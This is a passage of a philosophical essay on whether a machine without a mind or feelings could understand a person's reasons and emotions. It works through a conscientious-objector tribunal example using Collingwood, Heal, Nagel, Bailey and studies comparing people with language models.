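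Robson (2024) notes in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* that almost everyone has rejected the idea that two people can perform the very same act of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder interpretation of Collingwood. If Jane and Jim both recite the argument that Socrates is mortal, there are two recitals of one argument, and the historian recovers that shared argument, which is all the tribunal needs. But this interpretation makes the contrast with typewriters much weaker, because two typewriters can also produce the same argument. Typewriters don't grasp the argument, but showing this requires explaining what grasping an argument involves, and counting acts doesn't explain that.

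### Running one's own mind on another person's premises

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, working independently, proposed in 1986 that people do something similar to understand one another, and Alvin Goldman was an early defender of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains it with a game of chess. To predict her opponent's move, a player imagines having his position and aims. She then uses her own decision-making to choose a move and attributes that decision to him, so she doesn't need to store general information about how chess players think.

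Her decision-making must run *off-line* while she does this, which means it works as usual but does not control her actions. Suppose Frank is standing outside a café, wants a beer and decides to go in. A friend at home who isn't thirsty can imagine standing there and wanting a beer. He will reach an imagined decision to go in, but he will stay in his chair.

Even critics of the simulation account accept it in the simplest cases. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, ask how Stich could predict the answer Nichols will reach when he adds 123, 456 and 789 with pencil and paper. The obvious strategy is for Stich to do the sum himself, get 1,368, and expect Nichols to get the same. He has to assume that Nichols can add, but he needs no theory of how Nichols does it.

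Goldman treats the account as a scientific hypothesis about mechanisms in the brain, and the best evidence for it concerns visual imagination. Picturing a thing activates some of the same brain areas as seeing it. Patients with left neglect, who have no visual experience of the space to their left, also fail to imagine the left half of a scene. This suggests that people reuse their visual mechanisms to picture what someone else sees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little direct evidence that people reuse their belief-forming mechanisms when they imagine believing something. The tribunal member would have to reuse those mechanisms.

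### Heal's argument

Heal thinks the question about mechanisms is the wrong one. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994), she imagines a woman who can disconnect her own heart and experiment on it. To predict how a man's heart will respond to three flights of stairs, the woman gives her heart the corresponding inputs and measures the result, 120 beats per minute. The prediction will be right if the two hearts are alike in the relevant ways. Heal argues that the woman in effect has a theory of the heart. Each feature of her heart that affects the result works like one statement in a written theory, and if an illness changed that feature, the predictions that depend on it would change together.

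By the same reasoning, someone who predicts other people by running his own mind off-line has a theory of minds stored in an unusual form. If simulation only requires a similar mechanism to experiment on, it is hard to distinguish from the theory account. It would also give minds no special role, since an artificial heart that responded to stairs as human hearts do would serve the experimenter just as well.

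Heal therefore puts the disagreement in terms of people's abilities. She believes that the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern. The theory account instead treats thoughts as a separate subject, so only knowledge about thoughts would help someone work out what an economist who is thinking about bank rates will think next. Knowing about bank rates would help no more than it helps with looking after babies.

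Heal compares thinking another person's thoughts again with thinking about what is merely possible. Someone who wonders what would follow if bank rates rose uses the same ability as someone who believes they have risen, with some added sophistication. It makes no sense to suppose people have one theory for the actual world and another for possible worlds. Heal says that even if scientists found that the two kinds of thinking activate different brain areas, they would not have discovered two theories.

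She grants that people may know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But people can't work out from these truths alone what a particular set of beliefs will lead to when combined with a particular desire. A thought has its effects because of what it is about, and people can think about almost anything. Their conclusions also depend on their background knowledge and on whether anything unusual in the situation upsets the normal inference. Philosophers and AI researchers call this sort of difficulty the *frame problem*. It is very hard to specify in advance which of the many things a reasoner knows are relevant to a given question.

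Defenders of the theory account have to suppose that this problem has a finite solution and that everyone learned it in early childhood. Heal finds this unbelievable. If people have no such theory, they can work out what another person would conclude from his premises only by supposing the premises are true and thinking through what follows. The tribunal member could work out what a strict pacifist would say about ambulances because she could think about what ambulances do in a war. A list of facts about pacifists would have helped her only if somebody had already thought about ambulances and included them.

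The argument assumes that there is no theory of specific thinking that a human could know, and Heal says she does not attempt to prove this. The difficulties she cites are good evidence about what people can write down, and so about the strongest form of the theory account, but they are weaker evidence about machines that learn from examples. A language model has a finite number of parameters that nobody could learn as a theory, yet it draws sensible conclusions from premises on almost any subject.

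Heal's later essay *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (2000) discusses the common feeling that we can understand people in a way that we cannot understand rocks, plants and machines. If a mind were only a complicated mechanism inside the head, there would be nothing to understand from the inside. But a person's thoughts are rationally connected, and someone else can grasp the connections by entertaining thoughts with the same content. Heal suggests that this is what it means to grasp another person's point of view.

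Her contrast concerns what one can understand in this way, not who can do the understanding. Nobody can follow a washing machine's reasons for starting to spin, because it has none. This does not show that a machine cannot follow a person's reasons, unless we also assume that the machine cannot have thoughts with the same content as the person's.

### Jack, Pam and Cam

Heal later coined the term *co-cognition* for thinking about the same subject matter as someone else. She holds that thinking about others' thoughts requires co-cognition "in usual and central cases", and that this is true a priori, meaning it can be known without experiments. Nichols and Stich reply that this claim is ambiguous, and that it is either false or something nobody denies.

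Nichols and Stich first take Heal to mean that a person needs more than a minimal grasp of a subject to work out what someone else will think about it. In their example, Pam belongs to a New Age religion, and Jack is an atheist who knows nothing about it. He learns that Pam believes Sam's karma "has been prigilated to his nsisim" and that a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear". As Heal would predict, Jack cannot tell whether Pam also believes that Sam will lose his Clear. Then a friend tells him more of Pam's beliefs, including that hostile bekongs get their way unless something "debinates" the victim, and that nothing can debinate a person in Sam's condition. Now Jack can work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, although the words still mean nothing to him. Nichols and Stich conclude that Jack had lacked information about Pam's beliefs, not the ability to share them.

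Heal replied that Jack still co-cognises with Pam in a "very skeletal sense", because he understands words like "unless" and so grasps the logical form of her thoughts. Nichols and Stich then describe a case in which Jack lacks even that understanding. Cam belongs to another sect, and Jack doesn't understand even the words that connect its sentences. Sam tells him that whenever members have believed something of the form "p \* q" for more than three days, they come to believe "%q". Cam has held such a belief for weeks, so Jack can predict that Cam now believes the corresponding "%q". Nichols and Stich model this case on Searle's Chinese room, but use it to show how much someone can predict without understanding.

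The remaining, weaker reading is that people normally rely on co-cognition and could not cope without it. Nichols and Stich accept this, but say that nobody ever thought otherwise. They had themselves written that people usually predict others' beliefs by starting from their own. To predict what their wives would say if asked who the third president of the United States was, for example, they would first answer the question themselves.

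The case of Cam refutes the claim that nobody can predict a thought without sharing its subject matter. But Jack succeeds because Sam gives him the one rule he needs, and Sam could hardly give him the rules for everything Cam might come to think. Heal's remarks about the frame problem apply to this difficulty. Jack also cannot say why the new belief seemed to Cam to follow from the old one, so he can predict the belief but cannot explain it by Cam's reasons. If Heal's thesis is about explanation, the case is not a counterexample to it.

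In her longer answer to Nichols and Stich, *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation* (Heal, 2003), she separates two ideas that people had confused by calling both "simulation": a claim about how people's abilities are related, and a hypothesis about the mechanism behind those abilities. She defends the first as a priori. *Shared and Social Discourse* (Gallotti, 2019) describes how she later developed this claim. She argues that people ascribe thoughts to one another mainly to think together, not to predict or control each other. For example, a passenger on a bus realises that Mary wants to get off and that Paul thinks it is too early, and the three of them can then decide what to do. This seems right about friends on a bus, but a tribunal has to decide whether to believe an applicant, not make plans with him.

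### Stueber's case for empathy

In *Rediscovering Empathy*, Karsten Stueber argued that rethinking other people's thoughts, which he calls *re-enactive empathy*, is essential to understanding anyone as a rational agent, and not just something people usually do. Janet Levin, in her review of the book, sets out his two main arguments and rejects both.

One of Stueber's arguments develops the frame problem. We can use logic to work out which conclusions the applicant may draw from his beliefs, but not which of his many beliefs he ought to use when he decides whether to accept work in a field hospital. That depends on what he finds important in the situation. Stueber thinks we can judge this only by putting ourselves in the applicant's position and seeing what stands out. Levin answers that there may be approximate principles about what stands out to people with particular interests and values.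 If empathy leads to accurate predictions, people presumably resemble one another in what stands out to them, and an observer could in principle learn these resemblances without empathy. She concludes that empathy is useful and may be how people normally understand each other, but that Stueber has not shown it to be essential.

The other argument is that we have to imagine a belief as our own to see how it could be someone else's reason. Stueber infers this from the claim that a belief can be a person's reason only if that person holds it. Suppose a woman criticises President Clinton because she believes he had an affair. Her own belief is her reason, and someone else's having the same belief gives her no reason to do anything. Levin points out that people seldom mention their beliefs when they give reasons. The woman would say "because he had an affair", which is about Clinton, not her.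 If she later decided that the story was false, she might explain her earlier criticism by saying that she had believed it. To say this, she would need to know only that she had the belief and reasoned from it, and we can know the same about another person.

In *Understanding reasons without reenactment*, Daniel Hutto argues that knowing a person's story is often enough to understand their reasons. If the applicant says that his brother came home from an earlier war unable to speak, and that he himself joined the Quakers the same year, most listeners will see why he refuses to fight. Hutto says Stueber has not yet given a convincing case in which the story would not be enough. A defender of empathy could reply that listeners see the point of the story only because they imagine having such a brother. Even if they do, Stueber still has to show that nobody could see it in any other way.

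Levin's reply to the argument from the frame problem matters most for machines. She need only assume that there are regularities in what people find important, not that anyone could write them down. A language model trained on millions of accounts of what people cared about, and when, might have learned many of these regularities.

### Which kind of mind the rethinking needs

None of these philosophers makes the argument depend on sharing the other person's feelings. Collingwood writes that we shall never know how the flowers smelt in Epicurus's garden, and that we cannot relive the bitterness of the Roman general Marius, because feelings pass and only thoughts can be thought again. Heal stresses that her account of understanding from the inside does not cover *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. So the strongest case for needing a mind does not support the view that the knower has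 to be conscious in the sense of feeling anything.

Collingwood asks for something close to consciousness. The historian has to know that he is rethinking someone else's thought, and Collingwood believes that only a self-conscious mind can do this. A pupil who works through Euclid's proof is not yet a historian, because he may not know or care that the proof was Euclid's. Part of the requirement is to keep track of whose thoughts are whose, so that the tribunal member, for example, does not confuse the applicant's premises with her own. A machine could do that much. It may not amount to self-knowledge, and Collingwood would surely have said that it does not.

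Collingwood also says that readers must bring to a text "an experience sufficiently like" its author's. He does not set this standard very high, though it sounds like a demand for a human life. He claims to have rethought an argument of Plato's without knowing which philosophers Plato was attacking, and he fits the argument into debates of his own time. If someone in twentieth-century Oxford can understand Plato this way, readers don't need to have experienced the same debates as the author, but Collingwood gives no rule for how much other experience they need.

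On Heal's view, understanding the applicant's reasoning means entertaining thoughts about killing and ambulances, so anything that has no thoughts about them cannot understand it. This is a serious reason to accept the first premise of the argument against machines, provided that "mind" means having thoughts about things and "understanding" means explanation by reasons. It also makes the second premise harder to defend, because this is the sense in which machines most plausibly have minds. If a language model asked to argue from the applicant's premises writes that saving soldiers returns them to the fighting, it is at least producing the right thoughts in the right order, though Searle would say that it has only the words.

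Prediction requires even less. A pocket calculator can predict Nichols's sum as well as Stich can, because it only has to get the same total from the same numbers, and few people would say that it thinks about numbers. Some philosophers would not call this simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a definition that supports them, under which one state simulates another only if both are mental states, they resemble each other, and the same type of mechanism produces both. The entry's example is Rosanna, who reasons so powerfully that she can form an image of a yellow banana from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. Because she does not use her visual system, her image is not a simulation of seeing a banana under this definition, however accurate it is.

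### Machines that take the route

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes how they further trained Meta's open model Llama on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose records were held back from training better than existing psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure, or gave it a kind of task absent from its training.

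Centaur resembles someone who simulates more than someone who applies a theory. It processes the text the participant read and produces a choice, without weighing up a list of motives. The researchers treat that choice as a prediction of the participant's. But critics have pointed out that producing the same choices as people does not show that it reaches them in the same way. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall strings of digits far longer than anyone can hold in mind. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the experiments, so the text no longer stated what the participants were trying to do. The model still predicted their choices well on some tasks, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers.

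A model that can predict people's choices without being given the aim of their task has not been shown to reconstruct their reasons for acting. This may not matter to a researcher who wants only to forecast choices, but it should matter to someone who wants to know why people made them. Centaur may be more like Rosanna than like the tribunal member. Its training data also come from experiments, where people have little at stake, so its success there is weak evidence that it would do well with a man who is risking prison.

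In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) aim to build the simulation account into a machine, and they cite Gordon as an inspiration. Their system has to watch a scene, work out whether anything in it is an agent, and infer what that agent is trying to do. Any movement could in principle be an agent's doing, and they ask whether an apple that falls off a table wanted to fall. They propose that the system treat something as an agent if the system can predict its behavior with a variation of the system's own decision process.

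The system starts as a copy of a program that has already learned a game of its own. It assumes that some agent is acting in the scene, and predicts what will happen next with the rule

P(next state | present state, agent) = Σ P(action) × P(next state | present state, action)

The sign Σ means it adds up the results for all the actions the agent could take. It calculates P(action) from how much the agent would value each action's outcome, with better outcomes making an action more likely. It compares its prediction with what happens and adjusts its estimates of how the agent sees the scene, what each action does and what the agent values. Penalties during training keep these estimates close to the ones it learned in its own game. In terms of the simulation account, it starts from its own way of deciding and changes the premises until the conclusions match the other agent's behaviour.

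Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. The system's own game had been to collect three pieces of food. It then watched another program that had learned to go to the lower left edge, while a decoy moved at random. To see what the system had learned, the researchers let it play the edge game using the values it had inferred. After 35 rounds, it scored far better than random movement and nearly as well as the program it had watched. To do that, it had to discount the decoy, whose movements no set of values could predict well, and replace the value it had placed on food.

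The test is tiny, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge. The system could see the whole grid and had only one real agent to find. They compared it with random movement and with the program it imitated, but not with an observer that had never learned a game, so the result does not show how much the system's own decision process contributed. The result does show that a machine can interpret another agent through a decision process it first used for itself, even if the machine has no feelings and has had no upbringing.

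Kuhn and colleagues also chose an observer with the same structure as the agent it observed, for the same reason that Heal's experimenter needed a heart like other people's. Nobody knows how closely a language model's reasoning resembles a person's, and it may match the applicant's reasoning about ambulances but not about field hospitals. A tribunal that asked a machine to reason in the applicant's place would have to check its conclusions against what he said and did. It would have to check a tribunal member's conclusions in the same way, since she might have filled in his premises with her own.

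## Whether one must have felt it to understand it

An applicant's refusal may rest on feeling as well as argument. The man whose brother came home from war unable to speak may have felt sick at the sight of a uniform ever since. A tribunal member can reason about ambulances without feeling anything. But many people would say that she can't understand this part of his refusal unless she has known dread or grief herself, and that a machine that has never felt anything can't understand it at all. On this view, understanding people requires a mind in the sense of conscious experience.

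### The bat and the colour scientist

Thomas Nagel gave the classic argument for a limit of this kind in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, which is unlike any human sense. People can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that tells them only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought that more facts about the bat's brain would not help, because anyone can grasp those facts without taking the bat's point of view, and the bat's experience exists only from that point of view.

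Nagel thought that one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view, but that he could not know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth. A machine with no experience would have no point of view to start from, so it would not know what anyone's experience is like. But the argument concerns only how experiences feel. A zoologist who sees a bat swerve can say that it has detected a moth and is trying to catch it, and can often predict where it will go, without knowing what the echo is like for the bat.

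Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) makes a similar point with a human being. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads someone to say "The sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that physics leaves out some facts. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains only abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, and Jackson later abandoned his conclusion.

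What Mary could do before she left the room matters more for the tribunal's purposes. By hypothesis she could already predict what people would say about colours, so it is a premise of her story that prediction does not require the experience. She could also explain why a driver stops at a red light or a cook picks the reddest tomatoes. Her ignorance would matter only when someone is attracted by the look of red itself. If a woman buys a dress for its particular red, Mary can know that the colour pleased her, but not what was pleasing about it.

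Many motives resemble the buyer's, such as that of a prisoner who confesses to make the pain stop. Someone who has never been in pain can know that people will do almost anything to end it, but may not see why ending it seemed worth a confession. In such cases, not knowing what a state is like also leaves a gap in the explanation by reasons. Neither Nagel nor Jackson discussed motives, so neither says how large this gap is.

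### Seeing why a feeling seemed to fit

The philosopher Olivia Bailey has examined the gap most closely, in her work on empathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", and people had previously spoken of sympathy. It now has several meanings, including concern for someone who suffers and any knowledge of another's state of mind. Bailey (2021), in *Empathy with vicious perspectives*, uses it to mean imagining another person's situation from that person's point of view and feeling a matching emotion.

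She takes her model from Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher. An observer meets a mother whose child has just died and sees from her face and posture that she is deeply sad. He finds out what happened and imagines it as his own situation: he loved this child, expected her to outlive him, and lost her a few days ago. He then feels grief, which takes over his attention and may bring tears to his eyes, although he never forgets that his own child is alive. Finally, he compares what he feels with what the mother seems to feel. If he can feel only mild annoyance, he has failed to empathise.

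On Bailey's view, someone who feels an emotion of this sort sees its object in a certain light. A grieving person feels leaden, cries without meaning to, takes no pleasure in food and wants only to go back to bed. These reactions belong together because the person sees the death as an awful loss that calls for them. An observer who comes to feel grief sees the death the same way, and so sees why the mother's grief made sense to her. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) calls this *humane understanding*, the direct apprehension of the intelligibility of another person's emotion, and holds that empathy is its only source. A note in *Empathy with vicious perspectives* adds that thinking about the situation unemotionally can't provide it.

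A machine without emotions therefore has no humane understanding of anyone, however well it predicts what people will do. Unlike Nagel's argument, this one concerns motives, because emotion often moves a person to act, and to understand that person humanely is to see how the act seemed worth doing to someone feeling that emotion.

But the argument does not show that the machine would not know the motive. Bailey describes grief in words, and a reader who has never lost anyone can learn from the description that staying in bed looked like the only attractive option to a bereaved man. That explains why he missed work, even though the reader does not feel the attraction. We could refuse to call this understanding until the reader feels it too, but then the tribunal could seldom claim to understand an applicant, even when it had correctly identified his reason and could predict what he would do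 next.

Bailey also argues that very good people lack humane understanding of certain motives. She borrows the philosopher John McDowell's idea that a truly virtuous person is not even tempted to act badly. In her example, a shopper finds an unwatched pile of delicious pears. A morally mediocre shopper notices that she could pocket one, and the thought attracts her even if she resists it. The possibility never occurs to a thoroughly honest shopper. If emotions work in imagination as they do in life, the honest shopper can't feel the attraction by imagining herself as a thief either. Morton argues similarly in *Empathy for the devil* (2011) that decency has a "blinkering effect" on our ability to empathise with people who commit atrocities.

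Bailey argues that this need not make good people easy to fool, because a virtuous person can study how people with bad motives think and behave, and become quite good at guessing what they will do. In detective stories, the investigator often catches the villain by drawing on his own dark side. The virtuous person may need more effort than he does, because she has to study motives that he can imagine from his own.

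Her reply also applies to machines. A tribunal member who would never lie to escape danger can still learn how frightened liars behave, and nobody would disqualify her for her honesty. If she can judge a liar's motives without having felt the temptation to lie, then lacking that experience is not enough to disqualify a machine. She does differ from a machine because she has felt fear and other temptations, and Bailey allows that empathy comes in degrees. But the member will predict a liar's behavior from what she has learned about liars, and a machine can learn that too.

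Even two people with rich emotional lives may be unable to see things the same way. In *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist's imagination*, Bailey discusses an objection by the philosopher Peter Goldie. A timid man finds a bouncing puppy frightening without first reminding himself that he is timid. A bold woman who wants to share his view has to ask herself how a timid person would react, so she isn't seeing the puppy as he does. Bailey suggests that people may have more than one sensibility, as when a cheerful person draws on a melancholy streak to empathise with a gloomy friend. She admits that this idea may be hard to work out. If Goldie is right, humane understanding requires the observer to have the right kind of feelings, not just any feelings.

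### Understanding what one has never felt

People who deny that one must have felt something to understand it usually argue that we often understand what we have never felt. At the start of *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber repeats the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". He thinks reliving an experience makes understanding more certain but isn't necessary for interpreting what someone did. We share emotions such as ambition and jealousy more easily if we are prone to them ourselves, he says, but we can work out how a passion affected someone's actions even when it is far stronger than any we are capable of.

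This does not settle whether a machine can understand people, because Weber's reader has felt some ambition, even if less than Caesar's. People who lack an entire kind of experience provide a better test, and psychologists have studied what people blind from birth know about sight.

Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019), in *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye*, asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The verbs included words for looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and for giving off light, such as "blaze" and "flash". The two groups' judgments of the verbs about looking and light were indistinguishable. The blind participants knew that staring is longer and more intense than peeking, and that a blaze is steadier than a flash.

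Judy Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to name the usual colour of familiar things, such as yellow for bananas. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, but not two cars. They gave similar explanations and applied the same reasoning to invented objects. The blind participants understood why things have the colours they do, even though they knew fewer of the colours themselves.

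A study of pain comes closer to the tribunal's problem than blindness does, because blindness is not an emotion. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested 12 patients who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The patients knew about as much as other people about what hurts and recognised pain in faces about as well. But when they watched videos of painful accidents without seeing or hearing the victims react, they rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy rated others' pain higher.

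So first-hand experience seems to help when the other person gives no sign of what he feels. This partly supports the original claim, but it suggests only that experience makes judgments more accurate, not that people who have never felt pain can't understand it. The patients could still judge pain from its expression and from what they had been told about it.

A blind woman can hear and touch, and a patient who feels no pain can still feel fear or disgust, so each can use one kind of experience to make sense of another. A machine with no experience at all has nothing similar to build on. Currie (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, suggesting that emotion words may be special because a thing that can't feel any emotion may be unable to make sense of them. On her account, GPT-4o puts "love" and "care" together because the words are related in its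 training text, and it doesn't prefer one state to another. But she leaves open whether it can identify other people's feelings or reasons for acting.

Experiments can help show how much a system can learn about experience from words alone. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities*, Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli. The ratings correlated with people's, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel, the circle in which red runs through orange to yellow and back to red, from GPT-4's colour ratings. Text evidently contains a good deal of the structure of human experience. Nagel hoped for something like this when he proposed developing descriptions of experience that a person blind from birth could grasp. He expected them to convey its structure but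 leave something out.

Some philosophers also deny that understanding an emotion requires having it. The chapter *I Feel You* defends Max Scheler's view that we can be directly aware of another person's emotion, and understand why they have it, without feeling it ourselves. Ratcliffe's account in *Empathy without Simulation*, which is based on clinical practice, doesn't require the clinician to replicate the patient's experience either. Neither view gives much support to the idea that a machine could understand emotions, since both treat empathy as a kind of experience. Morton, in *Empathy and Imagination*, goes further. He separates feeling what another person feels from reacting suitably to their situation, and from making their troubles one's own concern. A person can react suitably without sharing the feeling, or even knowing what it is.

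### Whether imagining oneself in another's place helps

If feelings are a good guide to other people, those who deliberately rely on their feelings should judge others more accurately. The psychologist William Ickes developed a test of *empathic accuracy*, or how closely one person's guesses match what another was thinking or feeling. He secretly filmed two people talking, then asked each to watch the recording, stop it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and write it down. The partner then watched the same recording and tried to infer the entries, and judges scored how well the two matched. Judging accurately is harder than most people think. In Ickes's summary of this research, strangers score about 20% on average, close friends and married couples score up to about 35%, and almost nobody scores above 60%.

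Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether people judge another person's mind more accurately when they try to put themselves in that person's place. They first described some of their experiments to 336 people and asked them to predict the results. About 68% expected perspective-taking to make people more accurate, and 16% expected it to make them less accurate.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. Depending on the experiment, they named the emotion in photographs of faces or bodies, looked at a picture of someone's eyes and chose a word for what that person was thinking, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether people on video were answering questions truthfully. One group received no special instructions, and the other had to try to adopt the person's perspective "as if you were that person". In later experiments, participants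 predicted the opinions and preferences of partners, friends and strangers, such as which jokes or activities the other person would like.

Across all 25 experiments, people who tried perspective-taking were slightly less accurate than people given no instructions, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The average perspective-taker therefore did worse than about 59% of the control group. The individual results were inconsistent, so the safest conclusion is that perspective-taking gives no reliable benefit. In one experiment, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to consult their own feelings, and these participants did significantly worse than those given no instructions.

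Perspective-taking did change how people thought. In a false-belief task, it made them less likely to assume that others shared their knowledge. But setting aside one's own view improves a judgment only if something more accurate replaces that view. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming they matched their own.

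The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements of opinion. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 |
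|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 4.0 |
| Asked about half of the statements | 6.4 or 7.4, depending on which half |
| Asked about all of the statements | 8.6 |

Those who asked about half of the statements improved only on the ones they had discussed. On average, people thought they had predicted 13.7 answers exactly, but they had predicted 6.2. Those who had asked were not markedly more confident than those who had imagined.

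These experiments count against the idea that a judge gets closer to the truth by deliberately imagining herself in someone's position. They can't show that a mind is useless for understanding people, because every participant had one, and the control group was also free to imagine the other's perspective and probably did so some of the time. New information did help, and a machine can receive that too. But a tribunal can't rely on asking alone, because it has to decide whether the answer is honest.

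Another experiment that Eyal and colleagues describe suggests that having feelings helps people understand the feelings of others. Zhou and colleagues (2017) had people guess how someone felt about a series of emotionally powerful pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face. They presumably used their own reactions as a guide, which works because most people react to a given picture in similar ways. A machine without feelings could not do this, but it might learn from other people's reports how a picture makes people feel. Such reports can be very informative. In a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their own enjoyment of an event better from one other person's report than from details about the event.

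### Whether it helps to be alike

Seeing the pictures helped because the minds involved were similar, which suggests that an observer should be most accurate about people who resemble her or have lived through the same things. Sara Hodges and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Giving Birth to Empathy*. Women who had recently had a baby, women who were pregnant and women who had never been pregnant watched videos of new mothers talking about their experience. Women who had had a similar experience showed more concern for the mothers but inferred their thoughts about as accurately as the other women did.

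Psychologists used to explain misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people by saying that autistic people are bad at mindreading. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that the difficulty goes both ways, since non-autistic people also misread autistic people. He called this the *double empathy problem*. If he is right, an observer needs a mind like the other person's to understand them.

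Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, found evidence for Milton's view using moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's. Autistic and non-autistic adults moved triangles to represent actions such as one character mocking or coaxing another. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising the intended action when an autistic person had made the animation.

In *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective* (2020), Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story from person to person in nine chains of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster. But when Crompton and a larger team ran a similar experiment with 311 people in 2025, the mixed chains passed on information as well as the others. The larger study deserves more weight, so similarity between people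 probably doesn't matter much for passing on a story. It may still matter for reading intentions from movement, which the chains did not test.

Where likeness does help people understand each other, they may be using their own minds as a model, as in the simulation account, or they may have had more practice with people who move and talk as they do. If practice is the reason, a machine could gain the same advantage from enough examples. It would then be likely to do worst with people who are rare in its training data. An applicant who shows distress in an unusual way would have reason to worry about being judged by such a machine, as he would about a tribunal whose members had never met anyone like him.

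### People and language models compared

Alba Curry, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, has argued that conversational AI can't understand an emotion and therefore can't accurately judge whether the emotion is reasonable, as the university reports in *Conversational AI's empathetic responses are 'deeply morally problematic'*. She may be right that AI can't understand emotions, depending on what understanding means. Her claim that it therefore can't judge them accurately is a prediction, and researchers have tested something close to it.

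In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. The questions describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or how best to deal with it. In one, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit, and the right answer is for Michael to talk to his superior. The models answered 81% correctly on average, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals when 467 people took both.

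These models are now well behind the best available, so the comparison probably understates what current systems can do. But the tests use short written descriptions with a fixed set of answers, and the correct answer is usually the one experts or most people would choose. They therefore measure knowledge of how emotions normally work, while the tribunal needs to know what one man feels, who may not be typical.

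Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*. People wrote about a difficult situation in their own lives and rated their emotions. Microsoft's Bing Chat and human participants then estimated those emotions and wrote replies. The AI's estimates were more accurate overall, and its replies made the writers feel more heard. People felt less heard when the researchers told them a reply came from an AI than when they thought the same kind of reply came from a person.

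The label can't have changed how accurately the reply described their feelings. Being accurate about someone is therefore different from seeming to understand them, and research on replies to distress usually measures only the second. For example, in the four experiments in *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate Than Expert Humans* (Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 2025), 556 participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies by human writers, including trained crisis responders. The AI replies kept some of their advantage even when participants knew which ones they were. But the participants were reading about someone else's troubles, so the study doesn't show how the people in trouble would have felt.

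*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. People found a reply more empathic and supportive when they believed it came from a person. The difference was larger for replies that expressed shared feeling or care than for those that only showed an understanding of the situation.

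That fits Bailey's view of why humane understanding matters. She says people have a "complex but profound need" for it and value it for its own sake. In one of her examples, a worker is tempted to keep quiet about a manufacturing fault because he is afraid for his job. If a friend tells him she can see why people in general like to keep their jobs, her remark is true, but *Empathy with vicious perspectives* points out that it may make him feel worse. He wants her to feel how tempting it is to keep quiet. If a machine feels nothing, it can't give him that, however accurate it becomes.

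Whether machines feel anything is still disputed. *An AI cannot 'know' in every sense* (Poole, 2026) describes research by Anthropic that found "emotion-related representations" inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations resemble patterns in human psychology and influence what the model does, but the researchers say the finding doesn't show whether the model feels anything. The influence on behaviour may be all that matters for prediction, but someone who wants another to share their fear would need to know whether the machine feels anything.

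## Finding the real motive

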